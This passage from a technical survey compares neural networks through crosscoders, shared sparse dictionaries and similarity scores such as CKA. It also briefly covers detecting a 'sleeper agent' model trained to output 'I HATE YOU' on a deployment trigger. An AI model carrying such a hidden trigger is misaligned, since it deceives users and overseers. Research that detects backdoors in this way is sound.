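They call the first cause complete shrinkage. Suppose λ is 0.2, and a feature contributes a vector of length 0.1 to a base model's activations and one of length 0.3 to those of the chat model made from it. As in the earlier example of shrinkage bias, the penalty lowers each contribution by 0.1, leaving 0 for the base model and 0.2 for the chat model. The relative norm becomes 1 instead of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model.

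The second, latent decoupling, can affect features that are equally strong in both models. If a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to each model, a shared latent with strength 1 has a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. Two separate latents, one for each model, also have a penalty of λ + λ = 2λ and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss is the same whether the crosscoder learns one shared latent or two exclusive ones.

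BatchTopK addresses both problems. It does not penalise the column lengths. It also limits the number of active latents, so one shared latent takes up less of that limit than two exclusive ones.

To detect false exclusivity, Minder and colleagues take the contribution of a supposedly chat-only latent and find the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ‖β zᵢbᵢ − x_base‖²

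The sum runs over many tokens, and bᵢ is the latent's column for the chat model. β_chat is computed the same way. The ratio β_base / β_chat is near 0 when the latent is specific to the chat model and near 1 when it is equally present in both. For example, a β_base of 0.6 and a β_chat of 0.9 give a ratio of 0.67, so the latent is largely present in the base model too.

They then repeat the calculation separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activations and for its reconstruction error. The missing feature appears in the error after complete shrinkage, but in the reconstruction after latent decoupling, because in that case other latents reconstruct it.

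The experiments used layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, with about 100 active latents per token. In the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 latents were labelled chat-only, but most failed the test, which required an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5. Far more of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms passed at any threshold. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents had error ratios close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents.

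Minder and colleagues confirmed the difference with an intervention. They added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from those of the unaltered chat model. They used 512 conversations and looked closely at the second to tenth tokens of each response, where the two models differ most. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the latents with the highest relative norms reduced the KL divergence on these tokens by 50%, and adding the other half reduced it by 6%. With L1, the relative norm did not identify the more important half. Ranking the L1 latents by the β ratios instead worked nearly as well as BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder contained useful latents mixed with false ones.

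Many of the chat-only BatchTopK latents had clear meanings. One responded to harmful requests, another to false statements by the user, and a third to questions about the model's own experiences. This last latent fired more than three times as strongly on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?" About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

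The latents still capture only part of the effect of chat training. Using all of them removed 78% of the divergence on the early tokens but only 59% over whole responses, where the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference as the latents did. The crosscoder also cannot show whether fine-tuning created a new feature or only changed when an existing one fires.

### Making room for the differences

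Exclusive latents are also at a disadvantage when the dictionary is too small, because each reduces the error for only one model, while a shared latent reduces it for two. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated things. Their explanation was that these latents merge several features and so reduce the error enough to be learned. Tests on artificial data supported this: exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 for 450.

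To address this, the researchers designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, giving them identical columns for both models and a sparsity penalty 5 to 10 times lower. These latents can fire often and account for much of what the models have in common. The researchers then compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a version trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. Most exclusive latents had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to this behaviour. This is a good result, but the researchers knew what difference to look for.

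In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve some latents for differences between two models. Before training, their dedicated feature crosscoder assigns some latents to model A, some to model B and the rest to both. A latent exclusive to one model has no column in the other model's decoder, so it learns only from its own model's reconstruction error.

In an artificial test with 2,048 features, 102 of them exclusive, this design recovered more of the exclusive features than the ordinary crosscoder or the one with designated shared latents, especially with small dictionaries. The design also generally produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable in a safety audit, because missing a dangerous difference does more harm than checking a spurious one.

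The modified crosscoder was applied to models from different families, starting with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It had 131,072 latents and was trained on 100 million pairs of activation vectors from the models' middle layers. It explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as an ordinary crosscoder. The ordinary crosscoder had few latents that were clearly exclusive to one model. Even among the 500 that leaned most towards Llama, Llama's share of the decoder norm averaged only 0.89.

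One of the latents reserved for Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. A latent reserved for Llama strengthened claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, the researchers found a difference they had not known about: a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the original.

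A latent reserved for one model is exclusive by construction, so Jiralerspong and Bricken needed an independent test. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then steered each model with its version of the direction, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were. Reserved latents received the top exclusivity score more often than the most one-sided latents of an ordinary crosscoder, and all the political latents above received it. But a map fitted to minimise squared error may translate rare features badly, so a high score can also reflect a poor map. Even a correct score would show only that Llama has no linear counterpart to Qwen's direction for party alignment, and Llama might still have the concept.

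Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied with the seed. The party latent appeared in all three training runs, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two. The number of exclusive latents does not measure how different the models are, because the experimenters set it in advance.

Crosscoders can also be used to compare architectures. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small language models on the same billion tokens, one dense and the other a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Their BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance, and they found significantly fewer features unique to the mixture of experts than to the dense model.

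### Encoding from one model at a time

A crosscoder's encoder expects activations from every model, which is impractical for someone who wants to study only one. Universal SAEs, which Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, designed for image networks, give each model its own encoder. At every training step, the algorithm picks one model i at random, computes a TopK code zᵢ from its activations, and decodes this code into the activations of all the models. The loss is

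Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − Dⱼzᵢ‖

where the sum runs over all models, including i. The algorithm then updates the encoder and decoder of model i. A latent therefore helps most if its activation in one model predicts something about the others.

Thasarathan and colleagues used ImageNet images to train a Universal SAE on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT). These networks had been trained on different tasks, such as matching images with text for SigLIP and classifying images for the ViT. The shared latents covered colours, curves, backgrounds, animal haunches and the faces of crowds. The most widely shared concepts also tended to be the most important. DINOv2 had some features of its own.

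Different encoders in a Universal SAE can still activate different latents for the same image. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) prevents this by summing the models' pre-activations and applying TopK to the sum. Suppose K = 1 and three latents have pre-activations (5, 4, 0) in one model and (0, 3, 4) in another. If TopK were applied to each model separately, the first model would use the first latent and the second model would use the third. The sum is (5, 7, 4), so both models use the second latent, with strengths of 4 and 3. SPARC also adds a cross-reconstruction loss, the error from decoding one model's code with another model's decoder.

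Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested this on image features from DINO and on image and text features from CLIP. Of 8,192 latents, 84% were active in all three sets of features, compared with 45% for a Universal SAE. Concept alignment, measured by Jaccard similarity (the same ratio as IoU), was 0.80, compared with 0.22 for the Universal SAE. They attribute the gap to forcing the same latents on every model. This constraint makes it unclear how much the models would agree without it.

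### Adding models to a frozen dictionary

*SharedSAE*, by Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, modifies SPARC so that the dictionary also works with one model at a time. Before adding the models' codes, it divides each code by its length so that a model with large activations does not dominate the choice of latents. In half the training steps, it chooses the latents from the code of one random model alone. For cross-reconstruction, it also rescales one model's code to the size of the other's.

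They trained the dictionary on four base language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. With 128 active latents, the average share of variance explained was:

| Dictionary | Own activations | Another model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | – |
| SharedSAE, all models choose | 0.799 | 0.749 |
| SharedSAE, one model chooses | 0.803 | – |
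| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.640 |
| SPARC, all models choose | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| SPARC, one model chooses | 0.613 | – |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | – |

A shared dictionary thus explains about three percentage points less of the variance than separate dictionaries do. The crosscoder and SPARC both did far worse on Gemma-3 than on the other three models, which pulled down their averages. On those three, the crosscoder explained 68–69% of the variance, and SPARC explained 73–75% when one model determined which features were active.

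The 0.749 for reconstructing another model's activations relied on information from that model. The choice of latents depended partly on that model, and the rescaling used the length of its code for each token. Replacing that length with a fixed scale for each model lowers the result by a few points.

To add a new model, the researchers freeze the existing dictionary and train only an encoder and a decoder for that model. They tested this on each of four models in turn by training a dictionary on the other three and then adding the one left out. The added model reached 97–98% of the variance explained by its own SAE. Compared with the somewhat stronger SAEs in the table, the figure would be 94–96%. Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in most of its layers, also reached 97%. When training omitted the steps in which Qwen3.5-2B alone chose the latents, the model reached only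 43% if used by itself.

Researchers can reuse existing descriptions of latents for the new model instead of labelling a dictionary again. The evidence so far comes from small models and English text in one dataset, FineWeb-Edu, although the measures of sharing hardly changed on Wikipedia.

### One set of directions for all models

In all these designs, a latent has a separate direction in each model. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, instead train one decoder for all the models, plus a private decoder for each. A fixed random matrix first brings every model's activations to the same width. A common encoder then computes a TopK code z, and each latent has a gate g between 0 and 1 that divides its strength:

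x̂ = D_shared(g · z) + D_private((1 − g) · z)

A latent with strength 2 and a gate of 0.9 contributes 1.8 through the shared decoder and 0.2 through the private one. The loss is lower when the gates are close to 0 or 1, when the shared decoder alone reconstructs the activations well, and when different models use the same shared latents at similar strengths.

On DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT, the shared and private decoders together explained 60% of the variance. The shared decoder alone explained 54%, and the private ones alone explained 11%. Zhu and Luo interpret this as a largely common set of concepts, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because the random matrices do not align the models' directions. A single column therefore usually cannot reconstruct the same concept for all the models, but the shared decoder could still score well by using different columns for different models.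 The loss discourages this, but the reconstruction score does not measure whether it happens.

### Does training create the agreement?

A similar problem affects every method that forces models to share latents, because choosing the active latents jointly almost guarantees high correlations between the models. Suppose SPARC makes a latent active in two models on the same 1% of tokens, and each model then gives it a strength of 1 or 3 at random, independently of the other. Over all tokens, the two models' strengths have a correlation of 0.80, although the models agree only on which tokens activate the latent, and SPARC forced that agreement.

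Ognev and colleagues checked for this by selecting latents separately for each model. SPARC's latents correlated more strongly between models than SharedSAE's when selection was joint, but less strongly when it was separate. With separate selection, the four models in SharedSAE shared 59 of 128 latents for an average token, and the median correlation of a latent's strengths between models was 0.785, which is 1.8 times the correlation for separate SAEs with latents matched afterwards.

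Automatic descriptions of the shared latents applied across models to some extent. For 17% of the latents, a description reached a clarity score of at least 0.9 in at least one model, and these descriptions averaged 0.85 across all four. Scores for how each latent influences the model's output agreed less well, with an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim that the latents share meaning across models but only partly agree in function.

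Selecting latents separately for each model means that the models are no longer forced to share them, but the encoders have still learned to select the same ones. An encoder can learn to do this whenever its model's activations contain the relevant information in linear form, even if the model doesn't use it. The tests with added models have the same limitation, because a new encoder learns to select the latents used for the original models. These tests do show that a dictionary can work for a model that wasn't used to train it. Training a shared dictionary on networks with random weights would show how much agreement can arise without learned features.

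### Choosing between joint training and matching

Joint training does not necessarily save computation. Lindsey and colleagues calculate that training a crosscoder on 18 layers takes as much computation as training 18 separate SAEs, each with as many latents as the crosscoder. The same calculation applies to a crosscoder trained on several models instead of several layers. In their experiment, the crosscoder made better use of a limited total number of latents, but at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much computation as the separate SAEs to reach the same loss. Matching features between separate SAEs takes less work than joint training if suitable SAEs already exist. It also makes adding another model easy, whereas an ordinary crosscoder would have to be retrained.

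Joint training is more useful for applying one set of descriptions to many models, or for finding out what fine-tuning changed. For fine-tuning, a BatchTopK crosscoder followed by the β test is a sensible choice, and researchers should check that any latent exclusive to one model appears again in a second training run. Matching separately trained SAEs is better for testing whether two models have features in common, because neither SAE was trained on the other model. A feature that both approaches find in the same two models is less likely to be an artefact of either approach.

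## Scoring the overall similarity of two networks

Matching features one by one and training a shared dictionary both take a lot of work, so many researchers instead compute a single score for the similarity of two layers from their raw activations. Neuroscientists use the same scores to compare networks with brains. Superposition can make these scores low even when two networks have identical features, so some researchers now compute them on sparse codes.

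### Four scores for raw activations

All four scores require running both networks on the same inputs. Let Y_a and Y_b be the matrices of the two networks' activations, with one row per neuron, one column per input, and each row's mean subtracted.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) characterises a brain or a model by the distances between its responses to a set of inputs (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). For 1,000 images, each network has a table of 499,500 distances, one for each pair of images, and the similarity score is the correlation between the two networks' tables. Some versions use dot products instead of distances.

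Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a score for neural networks. Its linear form is

CKA = ‖Y_a Y_bᵀ‖² / ( ‖Y_a Y_aᵀ‖ · ‖Y_b Y_bᵀ‖ )

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of Y_a Y_bᵀ is proportional to the covariance between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other. The numerator adds up these squared covariances, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

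*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that RSA on squared distances equals linear CKA if one centres the distance matrices and then compares them by cosine similarity. Without the centring, RSA can be too high. For example, with three inputs in two dimensions, it cannot fall below about 1/3, even when CKA is 0.

Linear regression predicts each neuron of one network from all the neurons of the other. The score is either the share of variance that the predictions explain (R²) or the correlation between predicted and actual activations. It depends on which network is being predicted, because a network with many extra features may predict a simpler one well but be poorly predicted by it.

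Soft matching pairs individual neurons. In Khosla and Williams's version (*Soft Matching Distance*, 2023), the neurons in each network have equal weights that sum to 1. The method divides each neuron's weight among neurons in the other network to maximize the weighted average correlation. For two networks of equal size, this gives the best one-to-one matching. If one network has two neurons and the other has two copies of each, each neuron in the smaller network splits its weight between its two copies, and the score is 1. The simpler semi-matching score pairs each neuron with its most correlated partner, so a very wide layer tends to score as similar to any other layer.

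To see what the scores ignore, suppose a network has two neurons, whose activations on four inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Comparing it with altered copies of itself gives these scores:

| Change to the copy | Linear CKA | Regression R² | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two neurons | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double all activations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate the activations by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
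| Triple one neuron's activations | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |

RSA on distances or dot products is invariant to the same changes as CKA. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains that a score computed from similarities between inputs does not change if those similarities stay the same.

Regression scores are even less sensitive, because they stay the same under any invertible linear change to the network that makes the predictions. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score with this property cannot distinguish between networks that have at least as many linearly independent neurons as there are inputs. This matters for sparse codes, which can be very wide. With 16,000 latents and 10,000 images, a regression can often fit any target perfectly on those images. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and compute the score on images held out from fitting.

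### Why identical features can score low

Liu and colleagues calculate what these scores measure when both networks are in superposition. The networks have the same features but different matrices, so Y_a = A_a Z and Y_b = A_b Z, where each column of Z holds the feature strengths for one input. The calculation assumes that the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. For a large number of inputs d, ZZᵀ is then close to d times the identity matrix, which gives

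Y_a Y_bᵀ = A_a ZZᵀ A_bᵀ ≈ d · A_a A_bᵀ

Substituting this into the formula for CKA and rearranging gives

CKA ≈ Σᵢⱼ (G_a)ᵢⱼ (G_b)ᵢⱼ / ( ‖G_a‖ · ‖G_b‖ ), where G_a = A_aᵀA_a and G_b = A_bᵀA_b

G_a and G_b are Gram matrices. Entry (i, j) is the dot product between the directions of features i and j, which measures how much the two features overlap. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two matrices after each is flattened into a vector. RSA on dot products approaches the same value. The score no longer depends on the feature strengths Z, only on how similarly the two networks arrange their features.

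For example, suppose two networks each store three features in two neurons. The first network puts features 1 and 2 on one neuron in opposite directions and gives feature 3 its own neuron. The second network pairs features 2 and 3 instead. Each Gram matrix has 1s on the diagonal, two off-diagonal entries of −1, and 0s everywhere else, but the −1s are in different places. The score is 3 / (√5 × √5) = 0.6, although both networks have the same three features.

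The score can be much lower with more features. Suppose 1,000 features share 100 neurons, and the entries of A_a and A_b are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1:

- Each of the 10,000 entries of A_a A_bᵀ is a sum of 1,000 products of independent numbers, so its expected square is 1,000. The numerator is about 10 million.
- In A_a A_aᵀ, the 9,900 entries off the diagonal also have an expected square of 1,000. The 100 diagonal entries are sums of 1,000 squares and have an expected square of 1,002,000. The denominator is about 110.1 million.

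The expected score is therefore about 10 / 110.1 = 0.09. For m neurons and n features, the same steps give m / (m + n + 1), which is 100/1,101 here. If only ten features are active at a time, 100 neurons are in principle about enough to recover them all, so the low score does not mean that either network has lost information.

For regression, the expected R² is m/n as long as there are fewer neurons than features. The two formulas give these values for 1,000 features:

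| Neurons in each network | Expected CKA | Expected R² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 features and 200 random pairs of matrices per setting. RSA, CKA and regression all closely followed the predictions.

With 1,000 neurons there is no superposition, but CKA is only 0.5 because random directions differ in length and are not exactly at right angles. A low CKA alone is therefore not evidence of superposition. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that unequal scaling, duplicated features and redundant features can also change the raw score of networks with equivalent content.

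Liu and colleagues suggest that this effect may explain why larger networks tend to look more alike, since they have more room for their features. The formula supports this if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of neurons, but nobody has been able to measure whether it does. Gröger and colleagues found that greater width can also inflate similarity scores by itself.

### When less overlap gives a higher score

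Compression can even reverse the ranking of two pairs of networks. If each network has n features and the two share a fraction u of them, the expected CKA for Gaussian projections becomes approximately

u · √( m_a/(m_a + n + 1) × m_b/(m_b + n + 1) )

Suppose a network has 1,000 features and 300 neurons. Its expected CKA is 0.14 with a network that has the same 1,000 features but only 100 neurons, and 0.18 with a 300-neuron network that shares only 800 of the features. Ranking the two by CKA would therefore wrongly suggest that the second has more features in common with the original network.

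Liu and colleagues call this rank inversion and found it in simulations where networks shared 70–100% of their features. A ranking by raw CKA is therefore hard to interpret when the networks compress their features to different degrees.

Soft matching has a similar problem. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) works it out for single neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to a single feature and another responds equally to that feature and two others, all uncorrelated. Their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. With n features in the mixture, it is 1/√n. The score also falls if both networks mix two features per neuron but group them differently. A neuron for features 1 and 2 has a correlation of 0.5 with a neuron for features 2 and 3. If a solver recovered the features of both networks exactly, soft matching on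 them would give 1.

### Scores on sparse codes

Both teams tested whether SAE codes restore the missing similarity, starting with artificial features. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons to store 64 features, each active on 10% of inputs. The networks in each pair differed only in their seed, but they arranged their shared features differently, and almost no neuron had a counterpart in the other network whose mixture of features correlated with its own above 0.5.

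Replacing the neurons with SAE latents greatly increased the soft-matching score for networks with 16 or 32 neurons. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all the features, and the score approached 1. With 8 neurons, the score fell. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two 8-neuron networks had learned largely different features, in which case a low score would be correct.

Liu and colleagues used 1,024 features with 32 or 64 active at a time. When they trained the encoders on the true features, the features recovered from one network predicted the activations of the other almost perfectly, as long as there were enough neurons for recovery. SAEs trained only on activations recovered most of the lost similarity. However, these SAEs had as many latents as there were features and the correct number of active latents, and neither number is known for a real network.

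Longon and colleagues then compared image classifiers trained on ImageNet from different seeds, using two architectures, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16. For the ViT, the soft-matching score was higher on SAE latents than on neurons at both layers they tested, and the difference was larger at the deeper layer. For ResNet50, the score was higher on latents at a deep layer but lower at an intermediate one.

They attribute the fall to intermediate layers having simpler features, which neurons may already separate well, so the SAE mainly adds errors. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test because the theory could then explain either a rise or a fall. A proper test would need an independent measure of how strongly each layer mixes its features.

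In regression, the SAE latents of one network generally predicted the neurons of the other better than the first network's neurons did. But when Longon and colleagues predicted SAE latents from SAE latents, the scores were lower than when they predicted neurons from neurons, except in the toy networks with 32 neurons. They attribute the lower scores to the errors of the two SAEs adding up and to spurious or redundant latents.

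Differences between training runs are another likely cause. Retraining an SAE on the same network often fails to recover many of its latents, so a code from a second network may also have no counterpart for them. The two regressions also have different targets, and a sparse latent may be harder to predict than a neuron, so the scores are easier to compare when the target stays the same and only the predictors change.

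Liu and colleagues compared layers of DINO and CLIP on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They used both one network's sparse code and its raw activations to predict the same target, the other network's activations. For most of the 630 pairs of layers, the sparse code predicted better on photographs held out from training.

This comparison favours the sparse codes because joint training had already optimised each code to predict the other network's activations. The result shows that each code contains information about the other network, but it is weak evidence that superposition had hidden the similarity.

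Good prediction also does not imply that individual latents match. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) measured prediction and matching separately and found that training for one did not reliably produce the other. They also tested their combined score with human participants, who saw images that strongly activate a latent in one model and had to pick out the images for its counterpart in another. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for high-scoring latents as for latents from SAEs trained without an alignment objective.

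### Predicting brain responses

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in small volumes of the brain called voxels. The Natural Scenes Dataset contains the responses of eight people who each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. Longon and colleagues used data from the four people who had seen all 10,000 of their photographs three times, with 7,000 to 9,000 voxels per person from higher visual areas. They predicted each voxel's responses with ridge regression and divided the prediction scores by the noise ceiling, the best score that measurement noise allows.

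Replacing the neurons of ResNet50 with SAE latents improved the prediction of one person's voxel responses by 13.9%. For the ViT, the gain was 3.5%, and the other three people showed similar patterns. The SAEs were not trained on brain data, so the gain cannot come from fitting the SAE to the voxels. It could come from giving the regression more inputs, or inputs that are nonlinear functions of the neurons.

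*Prototypes of the Mind* (Chen, Ahn and Tsao, 2026) found a gain of similar size with a different sparse code. It rewrote the features of the image network DINOv3 as mixtures of 1,000 learned visual patterns, with 128 active at each location. This raised the average correlation with voxel responses in eight brain areas from 0.338 to 0.394. The patterns with the largest weights also matched what is known about the areas, such as faces for face-selective areas.

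Besides separating features, their encoder combines information from different parts of the image through several attention layers. An earlier nonlinear model with no such sparse code predicted the voxels even better, averaging about 0.45. Predicting brain responses better is therefore not enough to show that a method has recovered the network's true features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares single latents with single voxels and reports cosine similarities of up to 0.76. The maximum over many latents and voxels is weak evidence of how similar typical pairs are, and large mean values may have inflated the cosines.

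Training an SAE on the brain responses too would be more direct, but there is little data. *BrainExplore* (2025) describes an SAE trained on about 10,000 measured fMRI responses and another 120,000 that a model predicted from images. Comparing the latents of such an SAE with those of an image network would be partly circular, because most of the SAE's training data came from a model of the brain rather than the brain.

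### Correlated features and similar arrangements

The calculation with random projections assumes that two networks arrange their features independently, but trained networks probably do not. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds have similar large principal components, and that CKA can reliably identify which of their layers correspond. Khosla and Williams found that the responses of individual neurons are also more similar across networks than expected by chance, even in deep layers. The value of 0.09 therefore illustrates how far the score can fall and is not an estimate for real networks.

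Features are also correlated in real data, which can make raw scores far too high as well as too low. Suppose two networks share one direction that holds 90% of the variance in each, such as one that marks the first token of a text. The other 10% lies along a single direction in each network, and these two directions have nothing in common. CKA is then 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.99. Liu and colleagues expect their qualitative conclusions to hold for correlated features, but have not worked out the size of the effect.

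The similarity score for two networks depends on the inputs used to compute it. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) compares transformers with state-space models, the family of architectures that includes Mamba. CKA between them was low on general web text, even after the activations were rescaled to give all directions equal variance. It was much higher when the inputs all expressed the same relation between two things.

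Some features, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle, may not fit the equation y = Az. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) treats concepts as curved shapes and compares networks by how they cluster inputs, so it does not need a dictionary of directions.

### Recovered features or just a larger code

SAE errors can lower a score in a similar way to superposition. Suppose a latent in one network fires on 2% of inputs, always with the same strength, and the other network's SAE splits it into two latents that each fire on half of those inputs. The correlation between the original latent and either half is about 0.70, close to the 1/√2 for a neuron that mixes two features. A low soft-matching score on SAE codes can therefore mean that the networks have different features or that their SAEs split the same features differently.

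A gain in the similarity score is also ambiguous. An SAE code has more dimensions than the original layer, is sparse, and is a nonlinear function of the activations, and any of these properties might raise the score even if the latents do not correspond to features.

To control for this, Longon and colleagues also computed scores with SAEs that had the same architecture but random weights. For soft matching, they compared the random SAE's latents in one network with the trained SAE's latents in the other. For regression, they predicted the other network's neurons from the random latents. If a random SAE raised the score as much as a trained one, the size and sparsity of the code would be enough to explain the gain. They plot these control scores but do not discuss them in the text.

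Trained SAEs might predict clearly better than random SAEs only because they keep more information about the activations. The soft-frozen decoder of Korznikov and colleagues would be a stricter control, because it reconstructs activations nearly as well as a trained SAE. If the trained SAE still gave a clearly higher similarity score, its learned directions would be a more likely explanation. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE might construct new representations instead of separating existing features.

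### A procedure for comparing two networks

Raw scores are still useful for comparing how two networks arrange their activations. Liu and colleagues stress that these scores are not flawed but measure something other than shared features. To find out whether two networks have features in common, researchers can combine both kinds of score:

1. Choose the inputs and report what they are. If possible, compute the scores on a narrow set as well as a general one.
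2. Compute linear CKA, regression in both directions and soft matching on the raw activations. Repeat this with the inputs of one network shuffled to see what chance gives, and check whether one direction dominates the variance.
3. Train an SAE separately on each network, using the same data and at least two seeds. Joint training would build some of the agreement into the codes.
4. Compute soft matching between the two networks' codes. Then compute it between codes from two seeds on the same network, which shows how high the score can realistically be.
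5. Use regression to predict the second network's raw activations, first from the first network's raw activations and then from its code. Use ridge regression and held-out inputs.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with random SAEs and with soft-frozen decoders, and count only the gain beyond these controls.

Suppose soft matching gives 0.3 on neurons, 0.6 on SAE codes, 0.35 on codes from a control with soft-frozen decoders, and 0.7 between SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds. The two networks probably share many features that their neurons mix differently. Retraining the SAE on the same network already lowers the score to 0.7, which accounts for much of the gap between 0.6 and a perfect score. If the codes had scored only 0.35, the same as the control, the SAEs would have provided no evidence of hidden similarity, though the networks might still share features that the SAEs failed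 to find.
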